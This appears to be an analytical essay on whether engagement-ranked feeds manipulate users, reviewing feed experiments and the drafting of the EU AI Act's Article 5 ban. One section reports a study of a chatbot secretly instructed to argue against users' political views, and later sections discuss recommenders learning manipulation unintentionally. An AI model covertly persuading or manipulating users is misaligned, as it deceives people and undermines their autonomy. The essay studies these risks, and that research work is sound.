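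People who moved from the chronological feed to the algorithmic one became more engaged, by 0.14 standard deviations. Their views on policy and current events also shifted 0.12 standard deviations in a conservative direction. For example, 25% of them called the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable, compared with 20% of those who stayed on the chronological feed. They were also 7 percentage points less likely to view Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky, positively. Moving people from the algorithmic feed to the chronological one had no detectable effect on their political views. Neither switch affected party allegiance or affective polarization.

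The accounts that people followed help to explain the asymmetry. The algorithm showed users more posts from conservatives and political activists, and 58% fewer from news organisations. Some of these users then followed conservative accounts, whose posts also appear in the chronological feed. By the end, the chronological feeds of people who had switched to the algorithm contained 60% more posts from conservative accounts than the feeds of people who had stayed on the chronological setting. If Facebook's users had likewise spent years following accounts its algorithm suggested, those accounts would have remained in their feeds during three months of chronological order. The null result from 2020 is therefore weak evidence that feeds have no effect.

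One weakness is that the people who started on the chronological feed had chosen it, while most of the others had presumably kept the default. Gauthier and colleagues found the same asymmetry after adjusting for differences such as age and education. They could not adjust for traits such as a desire for control, which might lead someone both to choose a chronological feed and to react differently to losing it.

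This is the best field evidence for Russell's third premise, because a company's actual algorithm changed what people thought and whom they later followed. It gives less support to his sixth, about extremes. The shift came mainly from Republicans and independents, while Democrats hardly moved. An algorithm that made each user more extreme would presumably have pushed Democrats to the left. A simpler explanation seems to be that X showed everybody more conservative posts, which persuaded people already inclined to agree. Seven weeks may also be too short to see other changes, since the University of St.Gallen's *Algorithm on X effects political views in the USA*, a summary from Hodler's institution, suggests that opinions on current issues may shift faster than political identity.

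### What engagement ranking selects

*Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2025) tested whether users want what the algorithm picks, using a survey of 806 US Twitter users in February 2023. Two of the researchers, Carroll and Dragan, had earlier written with Russell about induced preference shifts. For each user, the researchers collected the first ten tweets in the engagement-ranked feed and the ten most recent tweets from accounts the user followed. They mixed the two sets and asked the user about each tweet, including whether they wanted to see tweets like it.

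The tweets the algorithm chose were angrier than those in the chronological feed by 0.47 standard deviations and more hostile to the other political side by 0.24. They also left readers feeling worse about that side, by 0.17. Users wanted the algorithm's tweets very slightly more overall, by 0.06 standard deviations, but wanted its political tweets less, by 0.18. Twitter's own tests had found that the engagement-ranked feed kept people on the site longer.

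These results concern the first premise, about what the algorithm maximises. Milli and colleagues found that the political posts that hold people's attention differ from the ones they say they want, which is a problem even if the feed doesn't change anyone. Their experiment asked about reactions to individual tweets at a single moment, so it can't show whether the feed has a lasting effect. A reader who thinks worse of the other party just after an angry tweet may have forgotten it by the evening.

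They also re-sorted each user's tweets, about twenty, by what the user had said they wanted. The new feed was less angry and less partisan, but mostly because it dropped tweets from the other side. Hostility towards the other side stayed about the same. This complicates Russell's remedy of asking people what they want, since their answers might produce a calmer but more one-sided feed. However, twenty tweets is a very small pool, and half of them came from the engagement ranking. With millions to choose from, a feed might include civil posts from the other side that people would welcome.

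*Crowdsourced audit of Twitter's recommender systems* also found that the algorithm strongly favoured engagement among tweets from early 2023, reducing the visibility of those with no likes by 88%. Part of this effect may be circular, because the auditors counted likes weeks after publication and a tweet that hardly anyone sees has little chance of getting any. The evidence that engagement ranking polarises audiences comes from more artificial settings than deployed feeds. In a controlled experiment, *Rewarding Engagement and Personalization in Popularity-Based Rankings Amplifies Extremism and Polarization* (2025) found that rewarding engagement and personalising the ranking together increased both audience polarisation and the consumption of ideologically extreme items.

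### Reordering posts without the platform's help

Outside researchers who can't change a platform's algorithm can still change what volunteers see in their browsers. *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes* (Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues, 2024) describes a browser extension that intercepted the X feed, used a language model to score the political posts, and rearranged them before the user saw them. *Science* published the work in 2025. The model checked for eight features, including hostility to the other party, support for political violence and opposition to bipartisan cooperation. Posts with at least four of these features counted as hostile and made up about a tenth of what participants normally saw.

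In the summer of 2024, 1,256 people completed the experiment, which consisted of three days of ordinary use followed by seven with a changed feed. One group saw 91% fewer hostile posts than its control group and ended up 2.1 degrees warmer towards the other party on a thermometer scale from 0 to 100. A separate group saw 23% more hostile posts than its own controls and ended up 2.5 degrees colder. Piccardi and colleagues equate each change with about three years of the long-run rise in US polarization.

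The extension moved people as far by adding about 11 hostile posts per person per day in one group as it did by pushing down about 85, nearly all of them, in the other. Adding posts may have a stronger effect, particularly as the added ones matched the reader's own politics. But the margins of error are wide. The true effect of removal could be anywhere between 0.2 and 4.1 degrees, so the similarity may be due to chance.

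Anger and sadness also fell when hostile posts disappeared and rose when there were more of them, but these effects were detectable only in surveys shown within the feed, not in the final questionnaire. The change in warmth also appeared in the questionnaire, so it is somewhat more likely to be a real change in the person, though the questionnaire came only a day after the trial ended.

In the forum debate over Russell's claim, reallyeli argued that feeds show extreme posts simply because people click on them. Piccardi and colleagues found that political posts drew more engagement than other posts, but that hostile political posts drew no more than moderate ones. People who saw fewer hostile posts reposted 0.46% of what they saw, compared with 0.74% in the control group, and those who saw more of them reposted more. Both differences fit reallyeli's explanation, but neither was statistically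 significant.

*The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Stray, Baker and colleagues, 2026) is a later, larger trial that changed feeds in different ways. It tested five alternative algorithms on Facebook, Reddit and X at once, from September 2024 to February 2025. Stray works at Berkeley's Center for Human-Compatible AI, which Russell founded. The team held a design competition, chose three entries and added two of its own. Some of the algorithms moved constructive posts up or insulting ones down. Others replaced political posts with ones that both parties might value or that broke political stereotypes, or added news from 95 outlets with varied politics. The sample was 9,386 US adults, of whom 2,729 kept their normal feeds.

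Taken together, the five algorithms reduced affective polarization by 0.027 standard deviations. The gap between how people felt about the two parties narrowed by about 1.5 degrees, as participants warmed to the other side and cooled slightly on their own. The two most effective algorithms each reduced polarization by a little over 0.04 standard deviations. One raised constructive posts and lowered insulting ones, and the other added news. The researchers found no effect on empathy for the other side, support for partisan violence, well-being or knowledge of the news. They had planned ten main outcomes in advance, so a polarization result significant only at the 5% level is not strong on its own, but it is more believable because Piccardi and colleagues had found something similar.

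With the changed feeds, people spent 22 seconds less a day on Facebook and 12 seconds less on Reddit, but 19 seconds more on X. If a platform's algorithm had learned to keep people engaged by polarising them, an algorithm that made them less polarised should have reduced the time they spent there. That fits the result on Facebook but not on X. Stray and colleagues conclude that one can't assume every platform has already found the most engaging feed, which is a problem for arguments that treat a feed's effects as the product of near-perfect optimisation. However, the time figures cover only desktop browsers, and a company may be maximising something other than time spent. Users also reported slightly worse experiences on the sites with the changed feeds.

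### A copy of YouTube

The best-known stories about radicalisation, such as the one about Trump rallies, were about YouTube. Liu, Hu and colleagues (2025) tested that idea in four experiments, reported in *Short-term exposure to filter-bubble recommendation systems has limited polarization effects*. They recruited 8,883 people in the United States, though they later excluded some. They built a site that looked like YouTube and stocked it with real videos and recommendations.

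In the first three experiments, participants watched an opening video about gun control or the minimum wage, then chose each next video from four suggestions, watching up to five in all. Three of the four suggestions took the same side as the last video for some participants, and two did for others. Sessions averaged 23 minutes, and participants answered questions about the issue a week before and immediately afterwards.

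The slanted suggestions changed what people watched. Conservatives who got them chose conservative videos 12 percentage points more often than conservatives who got balanced ones, and liberals chose liberal videos 6 points more often. But people picking at random would have shown a difference of about 12 points, because more of those videos were on offer. The results can therefore be explained without any change in taste. Participants picked videos from their own side about 5 points more often than chance would predict, but they seem to have had that preference already.

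In nearly every comparison, Liu and colleagues found no effect of the slanted suggestions on opinions about the issue, trust in the media or feelings about the parties. The exceptions came from the third experiment, where some participants became more conservative on the minimum wage by 0.03 or 0.05 on a scale from 0 to 1.

The fourth experiment tested escalation. Participants watched a fixed sequence of videos about the minimum wage that either stayed equally extreme or became steadily more so, and the escalating version had no additional effect. Moderates shifted slightly towards whichever side they had watched. Liu and colleagues call an escalating sequence a "rabbit hole". The European Commission uses the term more loosely, for a feed that keeps serving more of one kind of content because the user reacted to it. The first three experiments are closer to the Commission's definition.

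The researchers also checked whether YouTube's own suggestions escalated, and found that extreme videos led to suggestions of slightly more moderate ones. This does not refute older accounts of escalation, because the data were collected after YouTube changed its algorithm in 2019. The researchers also gathered the suggestions without any user's viewing history, and a system that learns about a person over months might behave quite differently from one that reacts only to the last video. The experiments are good evidence that a half-hour of one-sided suggestions does little to change most people's opinions, but they do not test the long, personalised exposure that Russell had in mind.

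### A chatbot that argued in secret

A company could also influence people by secretly instructing a chatbot to argue for a view. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested this on 3,160 registered voters from California, Florida and South Dakota. They built a general-purpose chatbot and gave people four weeks to get used to it. For the next eight weeks, some participants used a version secretly instructed to argue against their existing view on universal basic income (a regular government payment to everybody) whenever the subject came up naturally. The others used the ordinary chatbot, and some of them, chosen at random, had one openly persuasive conversation about basic income at the end.

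Eight weeks of covert argument shifted opinion by 0.034 standard deviations, compared with 0.36 for a single open conversation. In a hypothetical vote on paying everyone $1,500 a month, these shifts correspond to 1 percentage point for the covert argument, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero, and 21 points for the open conversation.

One reason is that the chatbot rarely made the covert argument. It brought up basic income in about 3.4% of conversations, and 40% of its users never saw a mention, even after the researchers added economic news and suggested topics to create more openings. But this explains only part of the gap. Among people who saw the argument, the estimated effect was still only 0.068, and people whose habits gave the chatbot more openings were no more persuaded. The covert passages were also short, with a median of 54 words per conversation, compared with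 212 in the open version.

The comparison somewhat favors the open conversation, because participants gave their opinions immediately after it, while a covert mention might have been weeks old. Among people who had an opening for the subject within a day of the final survey, the covert effect was about 0.10, still less than a third of the open one. Other evidence confirms that AI is persuasive when it argues openly. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI systems out-persuade expert humans*, found that AI systems out-argued world championship debaters and were nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real donations for charity.

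Some rules on manipulation, including part of the Article 5 ban, depend on whether a technique works outside a person's awareness. On these results, a rule that covered only hidden persuasion would apply to a version with a tenth of the effect and allow the stronger one. That is not necessarily a mistake. Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet*, distinguishes persuasion, which gives people reasons they can inspect and reject, from manipulation, which deceives them. On this view, hidden persuasion is wrong whether or not it works well, because it denies people the chance to refuse that an open argument gives them. But if a law also requires proof that the technique changed somebody's decision, that proof would be hard to obtain, because an effect of 0.034 standard deviations is barely detectable across 2,500 people and can't be detected in any one of them.

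Users of the covert chatbot rated it as slightly more biased and more inclined to persuade than other participants rated theirs, and were less willing to keep using it. Velez and colleagues infer that a company wanting a larger effect would have to make the persuasion more obvious. They add that auditors could detect such a chatbot by sending it the same questions over time and looking for more politicised answers.

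Neither point fully applies to feeds. The chatbot had to wait for an opening in the conversation, but a recommender chooses every item it shows. No single post reveals the selection, because someone else wrote it for their own reasons. When Piccardi and colleagues asked participants whether the extension had affected their experience of X, 74% said they had noticed nothing. Still, hidden selection has not produced large effects in these trials. The effect in the Prosocial Ranking Challenge was 0.027 standard deviations, close to the covert chatbot's 0.034, though the first figure measures feelings about parties and the second measures opinions on a policy.

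### Short trials and years of use

The longest feed experiment lasted six months, and most were much shorter. If a feed shifted its users' opinions by 0.01 standard deviations a month, the total after seven weeks would be about 0.016, too small for an experiment the size of Gauthier's to detect. After five years it would be 0.6, which is more than the effect of an open conversation with a persuasive chatbot. Nobody knows whether real effects build up like this, and they could instead level off or fade. Longer exposure did not bring larger effects in the trials. Six months of altered feeds narrowed the gap between the parties by 1.5 degrees, while a week without hostile posts warmed people to the other side by 2.1 degrees, although the two interventions differed too much for a proper comparison.

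Participants had also used feeds for years, so their friends, subscriptions and perhaps tastes already reflected what earlier algorithms had shown them. Milli and colleagues point out that their chronological baseline consisted of tweets from accounts that users may have found through the algorithm, so the difference between the two feeds could understate the algorithm's influence. Leaving a platform removes more of this earlier influence than changing its settings does. Gauthier and colleagues cite a 2018 experiment in which people who deactivated Facebook became less polarised.

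A trial that changes the feeds of a few thousand people doesn't change what everyone else posts. Politicians, journalists and influencers would probably adapt their posts to do well under a new algorithm if a platform introduced it for all users. Stray and colleagues expect their algorithms to work better at that scale, both for this reason and because they could not alter feeds on phones, where people do most of their scrolling. This prediction is plausible but untested. By the same reasoning, existing algorithms may have done more harm than any of these trials could detect, by rewarding people for writing angrier posts.

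None of the experiments tests Russell's fourth premise, that the algorithm learns to change users because doing so increases its reward, since the researchers could not see how the companies had trained their systems. X's shift towards conservative posts, for instance, could have come from a deliberate choice by the company, a short-horizon model that promoted whatever got clicks, or a long-horizon model that increased its reward by changing users.

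### Whether users became easier to predict

Russell's argument depends on users becoming more predictable, and none of these experiments reports measuring this. Surveys of attitudes are a poor substitute, because a user's politics and the predictability of her clicks can each change without the other. A rise in engagement would not be enough evidence either, since a feed can get more clicks by offering better posts.

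The closest thing to evidence that feed algorithms make users more predictable is Gauthier and colleagues' finding that people using X's algorithmic feed followed more conservative accounts. Following an account is a lasting choice that gives the platform some information about what the user will read next. But it could also make a user harder to predict if it added a new interest to her old ones, and the study did not check whether this happened.

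The data for a direct test may already exist. Over six months, Stray and colleagues recorded 196 million items that participants saw under six different feeds, and 84 million reactions to them. A researcher could train the same click model on the early weeks and on the late ones, and check whether its errors shrank more under the platforms' own algorithms than under the alternatives. The model would need the same amount of data about each person both times, because a longer history would by itself make its predictions more accurate.

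## How the ban on manipulative AI was drafted

The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, about eighteen months after Russell predicted rules against designs that manipulate preferences. The proposal banned one kind of manipulation, but its wording would not have covered the process he described. The Act needed the approval of the elected European Parliament and of the Council, which represents the member states' governments. Each drew up its own version of Article 5, and negotiators settled the final text in closed meetings known as trilogues.

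### Four versions of the text

The Commission's version of Article 5(1)(a) banned AI systems that used "subliminal techniques beyond a person's consciousness" to distort someone's behaviour in a way likely to cause physical or psychological harm. The usual example is a message flashed on a screen too briefly to notice. Article 5(1)(b) protected groups vulnerable because of age or disability, and also applied only to systems meant to distort their behaviour.

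The Council adopted its position on 6 December 2022. *Council's Common Position on Artificial Intelligence Act* (Pingen, 2023) reports that this position narrowed the Act's definition of AI to machine learning and approaches based on logic and knowledge. The narrower definition still covered feeds. The European Parliament (2023) adopted its amendments on 14 June 2023, and Digital Watch's *EU AI Act* (2023) set the three texts side by side during the negotiations. The final regulation followed in June 2024.

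| | Commission, 2021 | Council, 2022 | Parliament, 2023 | Final text, 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Techniques, point (a) | Subliminal | Subliminal | Subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive | As Parliament |
| Intent | "In order to" distort behaviour | Objective or effect | Objective or effect | Objective or effect |
| Impaired decision, point (a) | Not mentioned | Not mentioned | Required | Required |
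| Harm | Physical or psychological | Physical or psychological | Significant, of any kind | Significant, of any kind |
| Vulnerabilities, point (b) | Age, disability | Age, disability, social or economic situation | Open list, including personality traits | Age, disability, social or economic situation |
| Protected by point (b) | Members of a group | Members of a group | Individuals and groups | Individuals and groups |

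The final Article 5(1)(a) applies to techniques with "the objective, or the effect" of materially distorting people's behaviour "by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision". The technique must lead people to a decision they would not otherwise have taken, in a way that causes or is "reasonably likely" to cause significant harm. Most of this is Parliament's wording, which appears almost unchanged in Algolia's *Article 5*, a searchable copy of the provisional agreement.

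The Future of Privacy Forum also credits Parliament's amendments with adding the words "or the effect" and the protection of people in a weak social or economic position. But the Council had adopted both changes six months earlier, so neither was in dispute when the negotiations began. Parliament did add the reference to manipulative and deceptive techniques.

### What the new words changed

The phrase "or the effect" matters most for Russell's argument. It means that under the final text the distortion can be unplanned, and on his account the engineers did not set out to change anybody. At the company that compares two click predictors over ten items and keeps the one that happens to convert its users, nobody knows about the conversions. Nobody there deployed the predictor "in order to" distort behaviour, so the 2021 draft would not have applied. A regulator could have argued that the software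 itself had that aim, but this would have been a strained reading of a law addressed to companies.

The wider list of techniques removes a different obstacle. Users can see the posts in a feed but not why they were chosen. If the ban had covered only subliminal techniques, a platform could have argued that users could consciously perceive everything it displayed. That defense is harder to make against a charge of manipulation.

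However, the word "purposefully" seems to restore part of the intent requirement that "or the effect" removed. On a strict reading, someone must have intended the technique to be manipulative, even if no one intended it to distort behaviour. The ban would then not cover a feedback loop that no one designed. Under the looser reading in the Guidelines, a system can manipulate people without its provider intending it, but the Guidelines don't bind the courts.

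Parliament also made the ban harder to apply. The Commission's draft set no threshold for how severe the physical or psychological harm had to be. The final text covers any kind of harm, including financial loss, but the harm must be significant. It also adds the condition about informed decisions. This closely follows the wording of the definition of material distortion in the EU's 2005 directive on unfair commercial practices, which protects consumers from misleading and aggressive selling. That definition is easier to apply to a single purchase, such as a holiday someone books because of a fake countdown clock, than to a gradual narrowing of someone's interests through many small choices that did not feel like decisions.

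The final version of point (b) is narrower than Parliament's. Parliament wanted to protect people from the exploitation of any vulnerability, "including" their "known or predicted personality traits". A recommender could easily exploit such a trait without anyone naming it, for instance by learning from viewing times that a user finds it hard to turn away from arguments. The negotiators dropped personality traits and limited the list to age, disability and social or economic situation. Point (b) doesn't protect impulsive or lonely people unless one of these makes them vulnerable, although point (a) can still protect them.

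### Recital 29

A recital is a numbered paragraph at the start of an EU law that explains its purpose. Courts use recitals to interpret the articles but can't use them to override the articles' wording. Recital 29, which developed from Recital 16 of the draft, explains both parts of the Article 5 ban. Four of its points are relevant to feeds.

The final text extends the idea of manipulation to people who know about a technique but cannot resist it. A user who knows that autoplay keeps her watching can therefore still count as manipulated. The text also covers "harms that may be accumulated over time", a phrase that was in Parliament's version but not the Commission's. Without it, a platform could argue that no single recommendation had done significant harm.

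The recital distinguishes intent to distort behaviour from intent to harm. The company need not have intended the harm, as long as its manipulative practice caused it. But it may not be possible to assume that the company intended to distort behaviour if the distortion comes from factors outside the system that the company could not reasonably foresee or control. A platform might cite an election or a war as such a factor, but it would have more trouble citing its own ranking, particularly now that researchers have published so much about the effects of engagement ranking.

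Under the last point, "common and legitimate commercial practices", such as advertising, are not in themselves harmful manipulation if they comply with the law. This does not exempt all advertising, and it leaves open whether ranking posts by engagement, though common, is legitimate.

Krook (2025), in *Manipulation and the AI Act*, accepts that the Act's wording covers accumulated harm but thinks it unlikely to prevent it. He studied chatbots used for therapy, which could reinforce a person's low mood over months through conversations that each seem insignificant. His argument seems to apply to feeds too, since a long series of trivial steps is hard to recognise as manipulation while it is happening.

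### The amendment on recommender systems

Parliament also proposed regulating feeds without banning them. The AI Act places detailed duties on "high-risk" systems, and an annex lists the uses that count, such as sorting job applications. Parliament's amendment 740 would have added the systems that very large social media platforms use to recommend user-generated content. This would have covered the feeds of TikTok, Instagram and YouTube, but not Amazon's product suggestions or Netflix's film recommendations.

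Parliament's stated reason was that platforms of this size can strongly influence public opinion, elections and online safety. The amendment would have required the companies to meet standards for data quality, accuracy, robustness and human oversight, and to keep technical documentation for regulators. The Commission's draft already required this documentation to cover what a system "is designed to optimise for", and Parliament added a plain description of the system's main optimisation goals. The documentation would also have had to cover foreseeable unintended outcomes and risks to fundamental rights.

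The researchers who experimented on real feeds lacked this information, so they could not test whether the algorithms learn to change users. YouTube has chosen to publish a good deal about its ranking, but under this amendment regulators would not have had to rely on companies to volunteer such information. Regulators might still have missed an incentive created by how engineers chose between models if the company described only the objective used in training.

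Under another of Parliament's amendments, a listed system would have been high-risk, and so subject to these duties, only if it posed a significant risk to health, safety or fundamental rights. A platform that thought its feed posed no such risk could have notified the authorities, who would have had three months to object. A company that misclassified its system and launched it before that deadline would have risked a fine. The amendment would still have allowed a platform to maximise engagement, provided that it documented the goal and managed the risks.

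A similar idea had some support in Parliament the year before, when the member drafting the culture committee's opinion wanted more uses in education, media and culture on the high-risk list (European Parliament, 2022). The recommender clause was in the compromise text by May 2023, when Deloitte (2023) described it as a recent addition, but it was not on the Council's list. That July, the European consumer organisation BEUC urged negotiators to keep Parliament's list of high-risk uses, according to Agence Europe's *AI Act, BEUC wants European Parliament’s approach to prevail in interinstitutional negotiations*. BEUC was defending the whole list, so this is only weak evidence of what it thought about recommender feeds.

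The negotiators rejected the amendment, according to MLex's *EU's AI Act self-employment provisions raise social media scope-creep questions*. The final regulation does not explain the omission, and the trilogues were closed, so the reason can only be inferred. The most likely reason is overlap with the Digital Services Act, whose risk duties took effect for the first very large platforms in the middle of the negotiations. Parliament had anticipated this objection. Its text presented the new duties as a complement to the Digital Services Act and gave their enforcement to the same authorities. This would have reduced the duplication, though platforms would still have had to complete two sets of paperwork for the same feed.

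MLex adds that recommender systems might return to the high-risk category through the Act's provisions on self-employment, presumably because creators depend on feeds for their income. But the 2026 amendments to the Act postponed the high-risk duties for listed uses from August 2026 to December 2027.

### Critics who wanted preferences covered

While the institutions were negotiating, Franklin, Ashton and colleagues (2022) argued in *Missing Mechanisms of Manipulation in the EU AI Act* that the draft misunderstood how AI manipulates people. Drawing on cognitive psychology, they wanted the discussion of subliminal techniques to include behavioural science and the study of preference change, and the idea of vulnerability to reflect psychological differences between individuals. They also proposed adding lost time and damage to a person's right to an un-manipulated opinion as kinds of harm.

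A model by two of them shows why lost time might deserve a place. Gorman and Armstrong (2022), in *The dangers in algorithms learning humans’ values and irrationalities*, simulated a recommender that picks one video a day for each user from a thousand. Some features of a video, such as its genre, appeal to what the user enjoys. Others, such as cliffhangers, exploit what they call her irrationalities. The chance that she watches to the end is

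exp(−d² − k²)

where d is the distance between the video and her tastes, and k is the distance between its tricks and the ones that work on her. Watching is worth 10 − 100d² to her, compared with 0 for whatever else she would have done.

Suppose one video suits a viewer's tastes well (d² = 0.05), but its tricks don't work on her (k² = 0.6). She finishes it 52% of the time, and it is worth 5 to her. A second video suits her tastes less (d² = 0.2), but its tricks work on her (k² = 0.05). She finishes it 78% of the time, although it is worth −10 to her. A recommender rewarded for completed videos picks the second.

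In the simulation, a recommender that had complete information about its users got them to finish about 77% of its videos but left them worse off by 2.4 points on average. One that always chose the video they would most enjoy got them to finish only 46% but left them better off by about 3 points. The simulation shows that a short-horizon system can exploit its users without changing what they want, which a ban written only around preference change would miss. It cannot show that real feeds waste people's time, because the size of the loss depends on the values that Gorman and Armstrong assigned to watching.

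Cohen (2023), a legal scholar in Queensland, criticised the Commission's draft for protecting only vulnerable groups. She argued that machine learning can find and exploit weaknesses in an individual's decision-making that are unrelated to group membership. The final text partly addresses this criticism by also protecting individuals, but only those with one of the listed vulnerabilities.

Parliament's amendments of June 2023 partly addressed these critics' concerns but did not satisfy them. *Vague concepts in the EU AI Act will not protect citizens* objects that the amendments mentioned "personality traits" six times without defining the term. Franklin, Tomei and Gorman (2023), in *Strengthening the EU AI Act*, proposed protecting a person's full psychometric profile instead and offered definitions of "subliminal", "manipulative" and "deceptive". The negotiators deleted the references to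 personality traits. They left the three kinds of technique undefined in the Act's articles, so the Guidelines had to define them.

The proposal closest to Russell's argument was that "behaviour" should include preferences, because each influences the other. The final text did not include it. I doubt that adding it would have changed much by itself, because a feed gains from changing what a user wants only if she then behaves differently, and "behaviour" already covers that. An authority could have acted earlier, once it had measured a shift in preferences and before the shift caused a decision, though it would still have had to prove significant harm.

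The legislative texts record which institution adopted an amendment but not which outsiders had asked for it, so they can't show whether Russell asked for a change to Article 5. His argument resembles the critics', but that isn't evidence that he asked for one.

### Why the wording stayed narrow

The best reason for caution is Russell's own point that any useful machine will alter people's preferences. A ban on AI systems that change preferences would cover a music service that gives someone a taste for jazz and an app that helps a smoker lose the desire to smoke. If the ban covered only harmful changes, somebody would have to decide which changes are harmful. In the experiment on X, the algorithm made some users' opinions more conservative. Few people would want a public authority to fine a company because its users had become more conservative, or more liberal. The condition about informed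 decisions avoids this problem because it depends on how the company influenced people instead of what they ended up believing.

The size of the fines is another reason to prefer risk duties to a prohibition. A breach of Article 5 can cost a company 7% of its worldwide turnover, compared with 3% for a breach of the high-risk duties. A company facing such a penalty should be able to tell in advance whether its product is legal, which is difficult when the offence depends on an effect that experiments involving thousands of people can barely detect. Risk duties also let a regulator ask for a less drastic change to a feed that does some harm and some good, which a prohibition does not allow.

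Ordinary advertising is the clearest example of what a broad ban could accidentally prohibit. Nearly all advertising aims to make people want something they did not want before, and much of it now uses AI to choose the audience. The 2005 directive already prohibits unfair selling, with or without AI. Under a broad Article 5, a lawful advertisement could have become illegal because software had chosen who saw it.

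These are good arguments against banning preference change as such, but they are less convincing as a defence of the adopted text, which does not offer much certainty either. "Subliminal" was fairly clear, but "purposefully manipulative" is broader and much vaguer. The negotiators in effect accepted a vague description of the technique and relied on strict conditions about decisions and harm to keep the ban narrow. A company still has to guess whether its feed is manipulative, but it can be fairly confident that nobody will prove the feed meets those conditions.

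### The 2026 amendments

The EU revised the AI Act in July 2026 through a regulation called the Digital Omnibus on AI. The text (Council of the EU, 2026) adds two prohibitions to Article 5 and leaves points (a) and (b) unchanged. The new bans cover AI systems that produce sexual images of identifiable people without their consent, or child sexual abuse material. The bans apply from 2 December 2026, according to Abreu Advogados' *Digital Omnibus Regulation on AI* (2026).

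The new prohibitions show that a ban can be drafted without requiring proof of what a system did to a particular person's decisions. A provider breaks them by marketing a system intended to produce such images, or one that lacks adequate safeguards and whose design makes the images a foreseeable and reproducible result. A similar test for feeds could depend on whether a company's training rewards changes in users and whether the company has taken reasonable steps to prevent them. It would be harder to apply, because a harmful change in preferences is not as easy to recognise as an illegal image.

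The revision also changed who enforces the ban. The Commission's AI Office now has exclusive authority over AI systems built into very large online platforms, if the platform or its corporate group provides them. Ireland's plan to divide enforcement of Article 5 among several regulators therefore no longer applies to the largest feeds, though national authorities still oversee smaller ones. A national authority that suspects a very large platform can ask the AI Office to investigate, and the office must reply within four months.

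An examination of such a feed starts with the risk assessment the platform has already prepared under the Digital Services Act. The AI Office can still investigate a breach of the AI Act afterwards. But under the amending regulation's recitals, authorities may use information obtained under one law to enforce the other only if the company agrees.

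## Whether an engagement feed meets the conditions of the Article 5 ban

The feed that a platform would find hardest to defend is the long-horizon one from the worked example, which shows polarising items at a small immediate cost because the users it converts click more later. If Article 5(1)(a) doesn't cover that feed, it probably doesn't cover one that only predicts the next click. The Guidelines split the prohibition into four conditions:

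1. Someone places an AI system on the market, puts it into service or uses it.
2. The system deploys a subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive technique.
3. The technique has the objective or the effect of materially distorting behaviour, which means that it appreciably impairs people's ability to make an informed decision and leads them to a decision they would not otherwise have taken.
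4. The distorted behaviour causes significant harm, or is reasonably likely to.

All four conditions must hold, and a plausible causal link must connect the technique to the distortion and the distortion to the harm. The Future of Privacy Forum counts this link as a fifth condition. If a regulator had a 70% chance of establishing each of the last three conditions and the link, and these were independent, its chance of success would be 24%. One good experiment could support several of them, so they are not really independent, but the company needs to win on only one.

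*Commission publishes the Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence (AI) practices* (European Commission, 2025) presents the Guidelines as legal explanations with practical examples, but two of their paragraphs are in tension. In paragraph 57 of the February 2025 text, the Commission favours interpreting the prohibitions narrowly because breaches carry the highest fines. In paragraph 93, it favours a "comprehensive approach" to deciding whether harm is significant because the Act aims at a high level of protection. The two are easiest to reconcile if paragraph 57 is a rule for doubtful cases. Its general preference for narrow interpretation should not override a passage in which the Commission specifically includes something.

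### The system and its use

A regulator could easily show that an engagement feed meets the first condition. The Act's definition of an AI system lists recommendations among the possible outputs, and a platform that runs its own recommender both puts it into service and uses it.

A platform could still argue that the harm comes from features that don't use AI. Autoplay and infinite scroll are interface features that need no AI, and a feed that shows the newest posts first involves no machine learning. This argument is reasonable for a user who stays up late because the next clip starts by itself, but it is much weaker if the ranking model chose that clip because it would keep her watching.

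The company could also point out that other people wrote the posts. The AI Act does not change the Digital Services Act's rules on when platforms are liable for what their users publish. But a case about the feed would concern how the company selected and ordered the posts, all of which could be lawful.

### The technique

The Commission's description of subliminal techniques could cover a feed, even though the user consciously sees each post. Under paragraph 65, a subliminal technique must be able to influence people who remain unaware of the influence, how it works, or its effects on their decisions, values or opinions. Few users know how a ranking model works. In the browser experiment on X, three-quarters of participants noticed no change when researchers reordered their feeds.

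Most of the Commission's examples are images too brief to see or sounds too quiet to hear, but two come closer to describing a feed. "Misdirection" draws attention to some content so that people overlook the rest, and "temporal manipulation" alters people's sense of time and makes them impatient and dependent. A platform would reply that paragraph 65 gives a necessary but not sufficient condition for a technique to be subliminal. That seems right, because otherwise almost any software with obscure workings would qualify. The Future of Privacy Forum also warns that the reference to values and opinions is highly subjective and may be hard to apply.

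Deceptive techniques involve false or misleading information, so a feed of accurate posts is not deceptive in this sense. A platform might deceive its users by telling them that the feed just shows what they like while training it to do something else, but the case would then be about the company's statements.

A regulator's best option is the remaining category, purposefully manipulative techniques. The Commission defines these in paragraph 67 as techniques that are designed to influence behaviour in a way that undermines autonomy, or that "objectively aim" to do so. The word "objectively" lets an authority infer the aim from what the system does. In paragraph 69 the Commission also includes systems that manipulate people without any human intending it. It says a system could learn manipulation from training data that contains many instances of it, or from training that rewards human approval,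 if manipulation earns good ratings.

Neither example mentions a feed, but the second describes the long-horizon feed fairly well if clicks replace ratings. Krook also treats a recommender as a system that may have a built-in incentive to make users more predictable. He suggests several places to look for the missing intention, including the designers' aims, the product's purpose and its foreseeable effects. Relying on foreseeable effects would bring the test closer to negligence, which depends on the harm a careful company would have expected.

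A platform would concentrate its defence on the exception at the end of paragraph 69. If the manipulative behaviour is "merely incidental", the system does not count as using purposefully manipulative techniques, as long as the provider took appropriate measures against any significant harm that was reasonably likely. The Commission does not define "incidental". A company could say that it set out to increase viewing time and that any change in its users' politics was incidental. On this reading, the exception would cancel most of the rule, because a system that learns manipulation by itself nearly always does so while optimising for some other goal.

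### Four marks of manipulation

A more useful meaning of "incidental" comes from *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (Carroll, Chan and colleagues, 2023), which the Commission cites in the same paragraph. The paper reviews existing definitions of manipulation and finds that they draw on four features: incentive, intent, covertness and harm. The Commission cites it for the point about training data, but its introduction also covers systems trained on clicks and viewing time. Its example is a recommender that draws someone into a long video series, which she keeps watching because she has already put so much time into it.

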